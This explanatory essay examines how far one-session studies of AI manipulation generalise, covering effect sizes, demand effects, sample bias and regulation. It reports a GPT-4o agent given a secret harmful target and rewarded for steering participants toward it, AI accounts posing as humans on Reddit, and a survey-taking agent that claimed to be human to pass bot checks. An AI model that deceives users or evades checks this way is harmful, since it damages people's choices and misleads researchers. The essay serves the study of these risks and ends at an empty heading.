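# The external validity of short AI manipulation studies

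## What does a one-session manipulation study measure?

AI manipulation studies are experiments on whether a conversation with an AI system can change what people believe or choose. The system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a one-session study, each participant talks with the chatbot once, for anywhere from a few minutes to about an hour, and answers questions immediately afterwards. Most of the evidence on how far AI can manipulate people comes from these studies. But researchers are largely worried about people who use AI every day for months, and about systems more capable than today's. A study's external validity is how far its results hold for people, settings, times and systems other than those in the study.

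Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. A salesman who invents a rival buyer to hurry a decision is manipulating the customer, while a friend who talks someone out of buying a car by showing them the crash-test results is only persuading them. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person thinks it over, whereas manipulation interferes with that thinking.

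The results of an experiment do not show whether the AI persuaded participants or manipulated them, because a rating that moves from 4 to 7 looks the same either way. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues, whose experiments had 10,101 participants, call their outcome measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy. To study manipulation specifically, researchers have to build it into the design, usually by giving the AI a hidden goal that conflicts with the participant's interests.

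### One study from start to finish

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a one-session study with 233 adults. They recruited participants through posters on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and through Prolific, a British website where people take part in research for money. The experiment took about an hour and paid 80 yuan, roughly £8.

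Each participant worked through three everyday dilemmas, either about money (choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop) or about emotions (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work). Each dilemma came with a prewritten request for advice and four options. The researchers designed one option to be the best and the other three to be harmful in different ways. In the money dilemmas, one harmful option resembled an online scam, available only by pre-order and with few or no reviews. Another went over budget for features the shopper had not asked for, and the third looked cheap but had a subscription that would eventually push the cost over budget. In the emotional dilemmas, the harmful options were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

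Participants first rated all four options on a ten-point scale. They then discussed the dilemma with an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The agents all ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and differed only in their instructions. The neutral agent's instructions were to give unbiased help. The manipulative agent had one of the three harmful options as a secret target. It earned 100 points for persuading the participant to favor the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best option. A third agent had the same target and scoring, plus a list of tactics from the psychological literature, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt. All three agents had the participant's scores on a short personality test. Afterwards, the researchers told all participants the study's real purpose and which options were harmful.

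The researchers randomly assigned people to the agents while keeping the groups balanced on demographic and psychological measures, so any sizeable difference at the end should come from the agents. As expected, people with money dilemmas rated the secret target almost the same before the chat, averaging 5.53 in the neutral group and 5.54 in the manipulative group.

The main outcome was whether a participant's favourite option changed. Sabour and colleagues counted each participant's answer to each dilemma as one case:

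| Dilemmas | Agent | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Money | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Money | Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotions | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotions | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotions | Manipulative, with tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

In decisions about money, 61.4% of cases ended in a harmful move after a chat with the manipulative agent, compared with 28.3% after a chat with an agent that had no hidden goal. The effect of the manipulation is the difference, 33.1 percentage points. (These figures appear in both the results section and the supplementary tables; the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) Harmful moves include changes in preference from one harmful option to another, and some of the people who made these changes may be no worse off.

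The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these shares. Most participants also did not feel badly treated. In the money dilemmas, 86.8% of those who had met the manipulative agent described it as helpful. When the researchers asked for general impressions, 13.2% of that group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of the group whose agent had the tactics and nobody in the neutral group.

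The choice of control group affects the size of the result. In the money dilemmas, the average rating of the best option fell by 0.60 points after a chat with the manipulative agent and rose by 1.00 after a chat with the neutral one. So more than half of the gap between the groups comes from the neutral agent's good advice rather than the manipulative agent's harm. For the secret target, the gap comes from the manipulative agent, since the rating rose by 1.50 points with that agent and by only 0.21 with the neutral one. If the control group had read a leaflet instead, the same manipulative agent might have shown a noticeably smaller effect on the best option's rating.

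### Effect sizes and sample sizes

Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 people to a chatbot that argues for a new tax and another 100 to a control group that reads something unrelated. Afterwards, support for the tax averages 56 out of 100 in the chatbot group and 50 in the control group. The average treatment effect is the difference between these averages, 6 points. Different studies use different scales, so researchers need common units to compare their effects.

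Whether 6 points is a lot depends on how much people's answers vary anyway, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD in the imaginary study is 30 points, the effect is 6/30 = 0.2 SD, written as d = 0.2. For a yes-or-no outcome, the natural unit is the percentage point. If 40% of the chatbot group and 30% of the control group sign a petition, the effect is 10 percentage points, which is also a relative increase of one third.

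The same calculation works for the real study. After the chat about money, the secret target's rating averaged 7.04 in the manipulative group and 5.74 in the neutral group, with an SD of about 2.7 in both. The difference of 1.30 points is therefore 0.48 SD. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the manipulative group rated the target higher than about 68% of the neutral group did. That figure would be 58% for an effect of 0.2 SD and 50% for no effect.

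Small effects need large studies. Measured in SDs, the difference between two group averages has a typical chance error of √(2/n), where n is the number of people in each group. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which means the difference has to exceed 1.96 of these errors. To clear that bar in 80% of attempts (researchers call this 80% power), the true effect must be larger by another 0.84 errors. So d has to be at least 2.8 × √(2/n), and solving for n gives a handy rule:

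n ≈ 16/d² people per group

For d = 0.2, this comes to 16/0.04 = 400 people per group, or 800 in all. The imaginary tax study, with 100 per group, would miss a real effect of that size about seven times in ten.

Sabour and colleagues had about 40 people for each agent in each kind of dilemma. By the rule, the smallest effect they could reliably detect is about 0.6 SD if we count people, or about 0.4 SD if we count cases, of which there were nearly 120 per group. The right figure is somewhere in between, because three answers from one person carry less information than three answers from different people. A study of this size can show that a large effect exists, but it would probably miss a small one.

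### How developers and regulators use the results

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for catching dangerous abilities in new models, to cover harmful manipulation. A model crosses the new threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, to the point where one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale.

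Two months later the company applied the threshold to a new model, Gemini 3 Pro, and the main evidence was a one-session study. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people from Prolific either chatted with a model instructed to persuade them or read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers compared opinions before and after, and asked participants whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause. On most measures the models moved people more than the flashcards did. Gemini 3 Pro's results were not statistically significantly different from those of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company concluded that the new model had not reached the threshold.

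That conclusion may well be right, and Google DeepMind describes both the threshold and the assessment as exploratory, but the evidence is limited. Of the 610 participants, 421 talked to a model. Even if each of the two models had talked to 421 people, the sample-size rule implies that the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.2 SD or more between them, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The threshold also concerns change "over the course of interactions", but the study measured only one conversation. Other developers also publish assessments of this risk; xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for instance, has a section on harmful manipulation.

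Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers cannot ethically inflict real harm on participants, so any experiment has to measure something milder than what the law forbids.

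A different part of the Act covers the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives their developers one way to comply with it. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory to the Code must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyber-attacks. The text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers attempts to distort beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers, and specifically mentions influence that people cannot reasonably detect. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

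Signatories of the Code must also ensure that their evaluations have both internal and external validity.

### Internal and external validity

Internal validity is whether a result is correct for the experiment itself. Random assignment, enough participants and sound statistics all help. The main tests in the study by Sabour and colleagues treat 699 cases as if they came from 699 different people, but each person supplied three, so the results look more certain than they are. The gap between the agents remained large in another analysis that allowed for differences between individuals, so the basic finding seems sound.

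A study can pass all of these checks and still produce results that don't hold outside it. Under the Code, an evaluation is externally valid if it can serve as a proxy for "model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". The Code suggests that developers document how the two environments differ. This definition suits a test of hacking skill better than a test of manipulation, because in a manipulation study the participants, as well as the model, have to behave as they would elsewhere.

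A study can differ from the real world in its people, setting, time and AI system. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, for good ethical reasons. If illness makes people easier to manipulate, the study's figures understate the danger to those it excluded. The setting probably overstates the danger, because participants were choosing for an imaginary shopper, and people may give in more readily when a bad choice won't affect them.

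It is harder to guess whether the study's timing makes its estimate too high or too low. Participants gave their second rating straight after the chat, so the study would overstate an effect that fades within a week and understate one that builds up over months of daily advice. The choice of AI system could also bias the estimate in either direction. GPT-4o had instructions to manipulate and a points system for doing so, which ordinary assistants lack, but a more capable model with the same instructions might manipulate more effectively.

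Even a single design feature can thus cause errors in both directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Counting the sources of error in each direction does not help much, since one large error can outweigh several small ones.

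## Do participants answer as they think the researchers want?

People in a one-session study know they are being studied, and many can work out why. Some may then give the answers they think the researchers want. The resulting change in answers is called a demand effect. If participants report more persuasion than happened, the study overstates how dangerous AI is.

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, raised this worry long before chatbots. He described informal trials with a few people in each. In one, the experimenter asked people to do five push-ups. Acquaintances who had agreed to do him a favour typically replied "Why?", while others who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment replied "Where?" In another, the experimenter gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each needing 224 additions, and told them to keep working until he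 returned. He gave up first, after five and a half hours. Volunteers kept going for hours even when cards told them to tear up every sheet they finished. Orne concluded that volunteers want the study to succeed and try, often without realising it, to be a "good subject" whose behaviour supports the hypothesis.

A typical AI persuasion study gives participants who want to help the researchers plenty of clues about the expected result. They rate a policy, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate the policy again. When a test is given twice with a treatment in between, Orne wrote, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". The chatbot's arguments also show which way opinions are expected to move. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had some Americans chat with an AI that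 argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. A control group chatted about autumn. Participants noticed the attempt to persuade them, rating the persuasive chat 1.55 SD higher than the autumn chat on this measure.

Random assignment does not remove this bias, because the persuasive chat is itself the cue. The measured difference between the groups is made up as follows:

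measured effect = true effect + demand effect in the persuaded group − demand effect in the control group

Demand effects cancel if both groups feel the same pressure to answer as the researchers want. Here they don't cancel, because control participants who chat about autumn feel no pressure to change their minds about basic income.

### Measuring the pressure

One way to measure demand is to create it on purpose, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) did in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. About 19,000 people completed one of 11 standard tasks online, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. The researchers told some of them, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more" than they normally would, and told others the opposite. If people want to please the researchers, and these statements are clearer than any hint in the ordinary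 task, then the average answer people would give if they weren't thinking about the researchers must lie between the two groups' averages.

The gap between the groups averaged 0.13 SD and ranged from almost nothing to 0.29 SD, depending on the task. The gap averaged 0.6 SD when the messages were blunter, with one group told "You will do us a favor if you" give or invest more and the other told the opposite.

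These figures allow a rough check on the result from Velez and colleagues. After one persuasive chat, attitudes to basic income differed from the control group's by 0.36 SD. The gap between the two sets of instructions is an upper limit on the demand effect in any one group. If demand in the autumn group was zero, then:

true effect ≥ 0.36 − 0.13 = 0.23 SD

So demand could account for a little over a third of the measured effect. With the largest gap from the milder instructions, the minimum falls to 0.36 − 0.29 = 0.07 SD. With the average gap from the blunt instructions, it falls to −0.24 SD, so demand could explain the whole result. Sampling error could also lower the first minimum to about 0.18 SD, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.36 starts at 0.305.

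This calculation's weak point is the 0.13, which comes from games played for real money. Participants lose no money by shading an opinion in a policy survey, so demand effects may be stronger there. The method also assumes that participants learn something from the explicit instruction that they had not already guessed. This is reasonable in an investment game, but less so when they have just spent several minutes reading arguments for one side.

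Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told randomly chosen groups what the researchers expected to find. Many of the outcomes they measured were opinions. In one experiment, the hypothesis was that Americans would be less willing to attack a country developing nuclear weapons if it was a democracy. On average, people who had read the hypothesis produced the same results as people who had not.

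The researchers then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in the nuclear weapons experiment and by about 5 in another. It made no detectable difference in samples from a survey company. It seems that some people can produce a demand effect when paid to, but usually don't try to.

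Mummolo and Peterson also checked for bias among people who guess a study's purpose unaided. About a third did. People who had guessed the hypothesis of their first experiment showed an effect 6 points larger in their second, but that difference could easily be chance. Even if demand caused the whole difference, it would have raised the average effect only from about 18 points to 21.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an ill-intentioned researcher could fake a result by pushing two groups in opposite directions. It found no case, in the laboratory or online, where this removed or reversed an effect. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that the potential impact of these effects is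 limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays the less comforting suggestion that these results show no demand effects because participants don't read closely enough to notice what the researchers want. Mummolo and Peterson's figures give this some support. In their first two surveys, stating the hypothesis raised the share of participants who could later pick it from a list by only 10 to 22 percentage points. People who have to write replies to a chatbot can't stop paying attention so easily, so the reassuring results from ordinary surveys may not fully apply to chatbot studies.

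### When people know what the chatbot is for

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) comes closest to a demand test inside an AI conversation. In the study, 1,500 British adults chatted briefly with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group got no notice, a second saw a prominent label saying that the bot was an AI, and a third saw the label plus a card. The card told participants that the bot had been instructed to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it would not admit to persuading them.

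Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the full card. The label probably did nothing because 98–99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI anyway. People were also paying attention, since 97.8% of the label group correctly remembered the label afterwards.

Participants who read that card could tell which answer counted as success for the chatbot, yet they moved only half as far as those without it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that participants report being persuaded mainly to please the researchers. But it doesn't rule that idea out, because the card gave the aim of the campaign behind the chatbot, which participants may not have taken to be the researchers' aim. Participants who wanted to help could have guessed that the study was testing whether the card protects people, and reported less persuasion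 for that reason. Orne had similarly noticed that people "lean over backwards to be honest" when a study's purpose becomes too obvious.

A vaguer warning works about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing or another political question with an AI that usually argued against their view. Some first read a few sentences explaining that developers and others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. The warnings did not noticeably reduce people's trust in generative AI generally, so they seem to have made people more careful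 in this conversation without putting them off the technology. A longer lesson also helped in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), where people who spent about 15 minutes role-playing a language model in training were afterwards less likely to give in to persuasive AI.

Political suspicion has a similar but smaller effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control makes housing more affordable. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' view over three rounds. Before the chat, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a photo of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. Their agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 0.86 points on a five-point scale,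 compared with 1.20 in the control group, which is 28% less persuasion. Of those who read the message, 22.1% dropped the belief entirely, compared with 34.4% of the control group. In the transcripts, people who had read the message wrote more and argued more rather than ignoring the chatbot, which may explain why they were less persuaded.

People may argue with an AI less than they would with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies had described an AI's opinions as fixed, so participants presumably saw little point in trying to change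 them.

This may depend on the topic. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, chats with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognise their partner as an AI. Where Tomaino's pattern holds, it should carry over from studies to everyday chatbot use, because people in both know they are talking to a machine. It would not carry over to bots that pose as people on social media, whose targets might resist more than participants in a chatbot study do.

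### Ways of hiding the purpose

An active control group also discusses the topic with an AI, which makes the groups' experiences more alike. The study by Sabour and colleagues used a neutral agent for this, so participants in every group could expect some change. But the agents recommended different options, so participants who wanted to please the researchers would have followed whichever advice they got, and the groups' choices would have diverged for that reason alone.

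Researchers can also give both groups the same expectation. De Quidt and colleagues did this when measuring how much harder people work for performance pay. They told people with and without the pay that they expected high effort, and repeated the exercise saying they expected low effort. All the resulting estimates of the pay's effect were within 10% of the estimate made without stating an expectation. Researchers studying persuasion could similarly tell everyone that most people's opinions stay the same, if this is true.

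Researchers use cover stories to keep participants from guessing what they want. Mummolo and Peterson mention a researcher who presented a study of racial attitudes as one about "people and places in the news". In an AI study, a cover story can disguise why a chatbot has brought up basic income, but participants still read its arguments and then answer a question they have seen before. They also may not believe the story, since some people expect to be deceived, like the subject who told Orne, "Psychologists always lie!"

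Instead of repeating the question during the session, the researchers could ask it a week later, in a survey that appears to come from someone else. But real persuasion may also fade within a week, so a smaller effect could mean either less pressure or more forgetting. To separate the two, they could send half the participants a follow-up openly connected to the study and the other half a disguised one on the same day. If the disguised survey showed a smaller effect, the difference would be a fairly direct estimate of demand.

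The surest way to keep participants from giving the answers they think researchers want is not to tell them that there is a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, AI accounts posing as ordinary users left 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The most successful version used the poster's age, gender and politics, which an AI had inferred from their earlier posts. Its success rate was 18%, compared with about 3% for human users.

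Nobody on the forum was trying to please a researcher or had been put on guard by a consent form. People had chosen to post their opinions, and they awarded a delta to acknowledge publicly that they had changed their minds. But the sixfold difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The 3% was a general baseline for the forum, and the researchers had not randomly assigned posts to human or AI replies. They also excluded posts that later disappeared, which cut the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. And people who post on r/changemyview are unusually willing to reconsider. The experiment makes it hard to believe that AI persuasion exists only because paid participants are polite, but it didn't measure how much politeness adds to the effect in a normal study.

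The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content, and its moderators said they would have refused permission. "We think this was wrong", they told users in a statement that Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reprinted. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers abandoned the study after the backlash, so it harmed the public without producing a finished paper. An ethics board seems unlikely to approve a repeat.

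### Which way the bias runs

The answer depends on which real situation the study is meant to represent. Someone who knowingly debates politics with a chatbot at home is about as aware of its arguments as a participant in an overt study, but has no researcher to please. A one-session study therefore probably overstates the effect on that person slightly. A fair guess is that it overstates the effect by a third at most, and the survey evidence suggests less.

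Participants in overt studies usually know that someone is trying to influence them, while targets of hidden manipulation don't. This knowledge can weaken the persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card reduced the effect by 0.25 SD, about twice the average demand gap in the money games. The same arguments might therefore work better on people who suspect nothing. This applies less to studies that hide the AI's goal, as Sabour and colleagues did with some success.

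The advantage of secrecy may not last. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, users rated a discreetly slanted chatbot as slightly more biased than an ordinary one, and public arguments about "woke" AI could make many more people wary. But participants' awareness probably makes overt studies understate the risk of manipulation that stays hidden. There is also better evidence that participants resist influence than that they try to please researchers. Warnings about an AI's aims have repeatedly weakened its influence in live conversations, while telling survey participants the hypothesis has mostly not changed their answers.

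## Who takes part in these studies, and who is missing?

Most people in one-session studies take part in online research regularly, for money. They join a recruitment website, fill in a profile and choose from a list of studies. Prolific, which Sabour and colleagues and Google DeepMind both used, has about 200,000 active users, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Nearly 170,000 active users live in the US, the UK or Canada, according to figures in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

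Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour, recommends £9 or $12, and warns that low pay attracts a narrower range of people. Researchers also add their own filters. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), a study of how search results and AI-generated podcasts influence opinions, recruited 550 Americans aged 18 to 50 who had completed more than 40 tasks on Prolific and had over 90% of that work approved. Requiring a track record keeps out newcomers as well as careless participants. The age limit excluded more than a third of American adults.

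### How participants differ from the public

Regular participants have a lot of practice. *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (Adamo and Cantarella, 2026) surveyed 1,632 recently active Prolific users in Britain. Their average age was 38, and 62% had a degree. On average they had completed about 795 approved tasks over 2.7 years, and they reported doing 14 in their most recent working week, for about £24.

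Practice could make people harder to manipulate. In *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), a study of fraudulent emails, 75% of the Prolific participants rated their familiarity with email scams at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who report such familiarity may be quicker than most to spot the scam-like option in a study such as Sabour and colleagues'.

Participants' attentiveness probably makes them easier to persuade, because careful readers take in more of a chatbot's arguments. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* compared nine sources of participants, with 13,053 people in all. Samples that used demographic quotas resembled the population more closely, but their members paid less attention, largely because more of them were on their phones. Researchers who choose a source for its attentive participants may therefore get a less representative sample.

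*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports a direct comparison from late 2024. The researchers put the same questions to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from Ipsos, a polling company. They had chosen Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, and the Prolific group did match the census on age and sex. It was less typical in other ways:

| | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 51% | 39% |
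| Did not finish high school | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Not religious | 36% | 22% |
| Had talked with an AI or robot | 64% | 29% |

The two samples gave significantly different answers to 82% of the survey's items, even after census weighting. Prolific participants may also spend their time differently. *The Daily Lives of Crowdsourced U.S. Respondents* used time diaries and found that people from Prolific and Mechanical Turk spend more time at home and more time alone than other Americans.

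For research on chatbots, participants' familiarity with AI is partly an advantage. In a 2026 survey by Sehgal and colleagues, 63% of Prolific users said they used ChatGPT at least weekly and 32% at least daily, so researchers can recruit plenty of regular users there. These users may be younger than other participants. Only 7.6% of the 408 weekly users who shared their ChatGPT histories with the researchers were 55 or older, compared with 17.4% of a general Prolific sample. But daily users include both people who check a recipe and people who confide in a chatbot for hours, and researchers can learn little about the second group from a sample full of the first.

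### When an unusual sample gives the wrong answer

An unusual sample can still give a correct estimate of an effect. Suppose Prolific participants like a new tax more than the public does. Random assignment spreads that enthusiasm evenly across the chatbot and control groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. The estimate is wrong for the public only if the sample differs from the public in some trait that affects how much a chatbot changes people's opinions.

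With two kinds of people, the average effect is:

average effect = share of group A × effect on A + share of group B × effect on B

Take the shares from the table above, and imagine a chatbot that moves people who have talked with an AI before by 4 points and everyone else by 10. The study would find an average of 0.64 × 4 + 0.36 × 10 = 6.2 points. For the public, the average would be 0.29 × 4 + 0.71 × 10 = 8.3 points, so the study would understate the effect by about a quarter. Other assumptions give other errors:

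| Assumption | Effect on experienced users | Effect on others | Average in the study | Average in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone responds alike | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Experienced users resist more | 4 | 10 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Experienced users trust AI more | 10 | 4 | 7.8 | 5.7 |

Researchers can correct the error by reweighting. They count each experienced user as 0.29/0.64 = 0.45 of a person and each other participant as 0.71/0.36 = 1.97 people, so that the weighted sample has the same share of experienced users as the public. This makes the estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on the smaller group. With these weights, 1,000 participants give an estimate about as precise as 650 people drawn from the public at random.

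Reweighting gets less reliable as a group gets rarer. In a Prolific sample of 1,000 with the education levels above, seven people who did not finish high school would have to represent 104. Researchers also have to know which traits matter. In the Ipsos comparison, Prolific participants showed less moral concern for AI, and differences in demographics and AI experience accounted for only 4.3% of the gap. That gap is in opinions, though, and doesn't directly measure how easily either group changes its mind.

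### Do effects carry over to other people?

In survey experiments, political scientists have often found similar effects in paid online samples and in random samples of the public. Random samples also miss many people, because fewer than 10% of those invited to a modern survey may answer. *Generalizing toward nonrespondents* (2024) found broadly similar effects among eager and reluctant participants, which is encouraging. But the reluctant participants still took part, and may not resemble people who never would.

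The size of AI's persuasive effect can differ between countries. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes experiments in which chatbots argued for election candidates. In the US, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots often shifted preferences by up to 10 points, about three times as far as in the US.

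David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests that Americans had already heard most of the arguments about two very famous candidates. If so, the relevant difference between participants is how much they already know about the topic, which researchers could measure and reweight for. The countries also differed in their candidates and campaigns, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of different participants. Akbulut and colleagues, who recruited in India as well as in Britain and the US, also found that results varied by country.

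The average result of a one-session study is probably a reasonable guide to how similar adults in the same country would respond to the same conversation, but it is a much weaker guide to how people whom researchers never recruit would respond.

### Who never enrols

Children are the group most clearly missing from these studies. Those described so far recruited adults, and Prolific's participants are adults too. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with a current physical or mental illness. People going through a breakdown, a divorce or a debt crisis are unlikely to look for paid studies, and if they did, an ethics board would have good reason to stop researchers from exposing them to a manipulative chatbot.

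Speakers of most of the world's languages are also missing. *SCOOTER* (2025) ran six experiments on altered images through Prolific, and most participants spoke Germanic, Romance or Slavic languages. Researchers often narrow the range further. The email study, for example, accepted only Americans whose first language was English.

Weighting can't correct for groups that are entirely missing from the sample, such as children, people in crisis, and speakers of other languages. Their absence probably makes the danger to children and people in crisis look smaller than it is, because both groups may have less practice or less energy for resisting pressure. Severe but rare harm is also the main worry for these two groups. The direction of the error is harder to guess for other languages. A chatbot may argue less fluently in Yoruba than in English, but its Yoruba-speaking users may also have fewer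 other sources to check it against.

### AI agents posing as participants

Some participants may not be people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini model with a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, the agent received an invented person's age, education, income and home state, along with a record of its earlier answers. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

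Westwood gave the agent 20 standard attention checks, 300 times each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. When asked to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for an AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

The agent could also often tell what researchers wanted. Westwood gave it Mummolo and Peterson's experiment about attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and it correctly guessed the purpose in 85% of runs with one version and 96% with the other. Only about a third of Mummolo and Peterson's human participants guessed what a study was about. An AI respondent could therefore introduce demand effects that human participants mostly don't show.

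It is easier for an AI agent to pass a survey's checks than to get into the survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent on a site like Prolific would also need a verified identity and a believable history across many studies. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the rival site CloudResearch, makes the same point in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, comparing the two tasks to robbing a piggy bank and robbing a bank vault.

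Estimates of how many AI agents get into online survey samples vary. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer on every other platform, and the flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than of language models. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector it used. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the detector.

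Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, got higher figures with different tests. According to the Association for Psychological Science, about 6% of respondents failed these tests on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. Since 2.4% of people tested in person also failed, the Prolific figure suggests about 4% of respondents there were AI agents.

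Real people also ask chatbots for help with studies. Sehgal and colleagues matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 users with records of 712,930 Prolific submissions. Most of the users had used ChatGPT for at least one submission, but it had contributed to only 1% of all submissions, and 5% of the users accounted for 64% of those. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, so there was little to deter participants from using it. The true rate of chatbot use could be higher, because most of these people also used other chatbots.

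Platforms have responded with stricter checks. CloudResearch asks for government identification and a matching selfie, and monitors how people type and move the mouse. Prolific's *Participant vetting and identifiers* lists identity verification and more than 110 quality checks, up from 50 in an earlier version. Researchers can also add their own defences. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste, which reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data.

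Detecting agents from their answers alone is harder. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), existing detectors did little better than chance on surveys that AI agents had completed. A method based on patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the average detection score from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

For now, AI respondents are probably a small problem in studies that use a well-run platform and a serious one in studies that use unfiltered Mechanical Turk data. How much a few of them distort the results depends on how they react to persuasion.

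### Replacing participants with models

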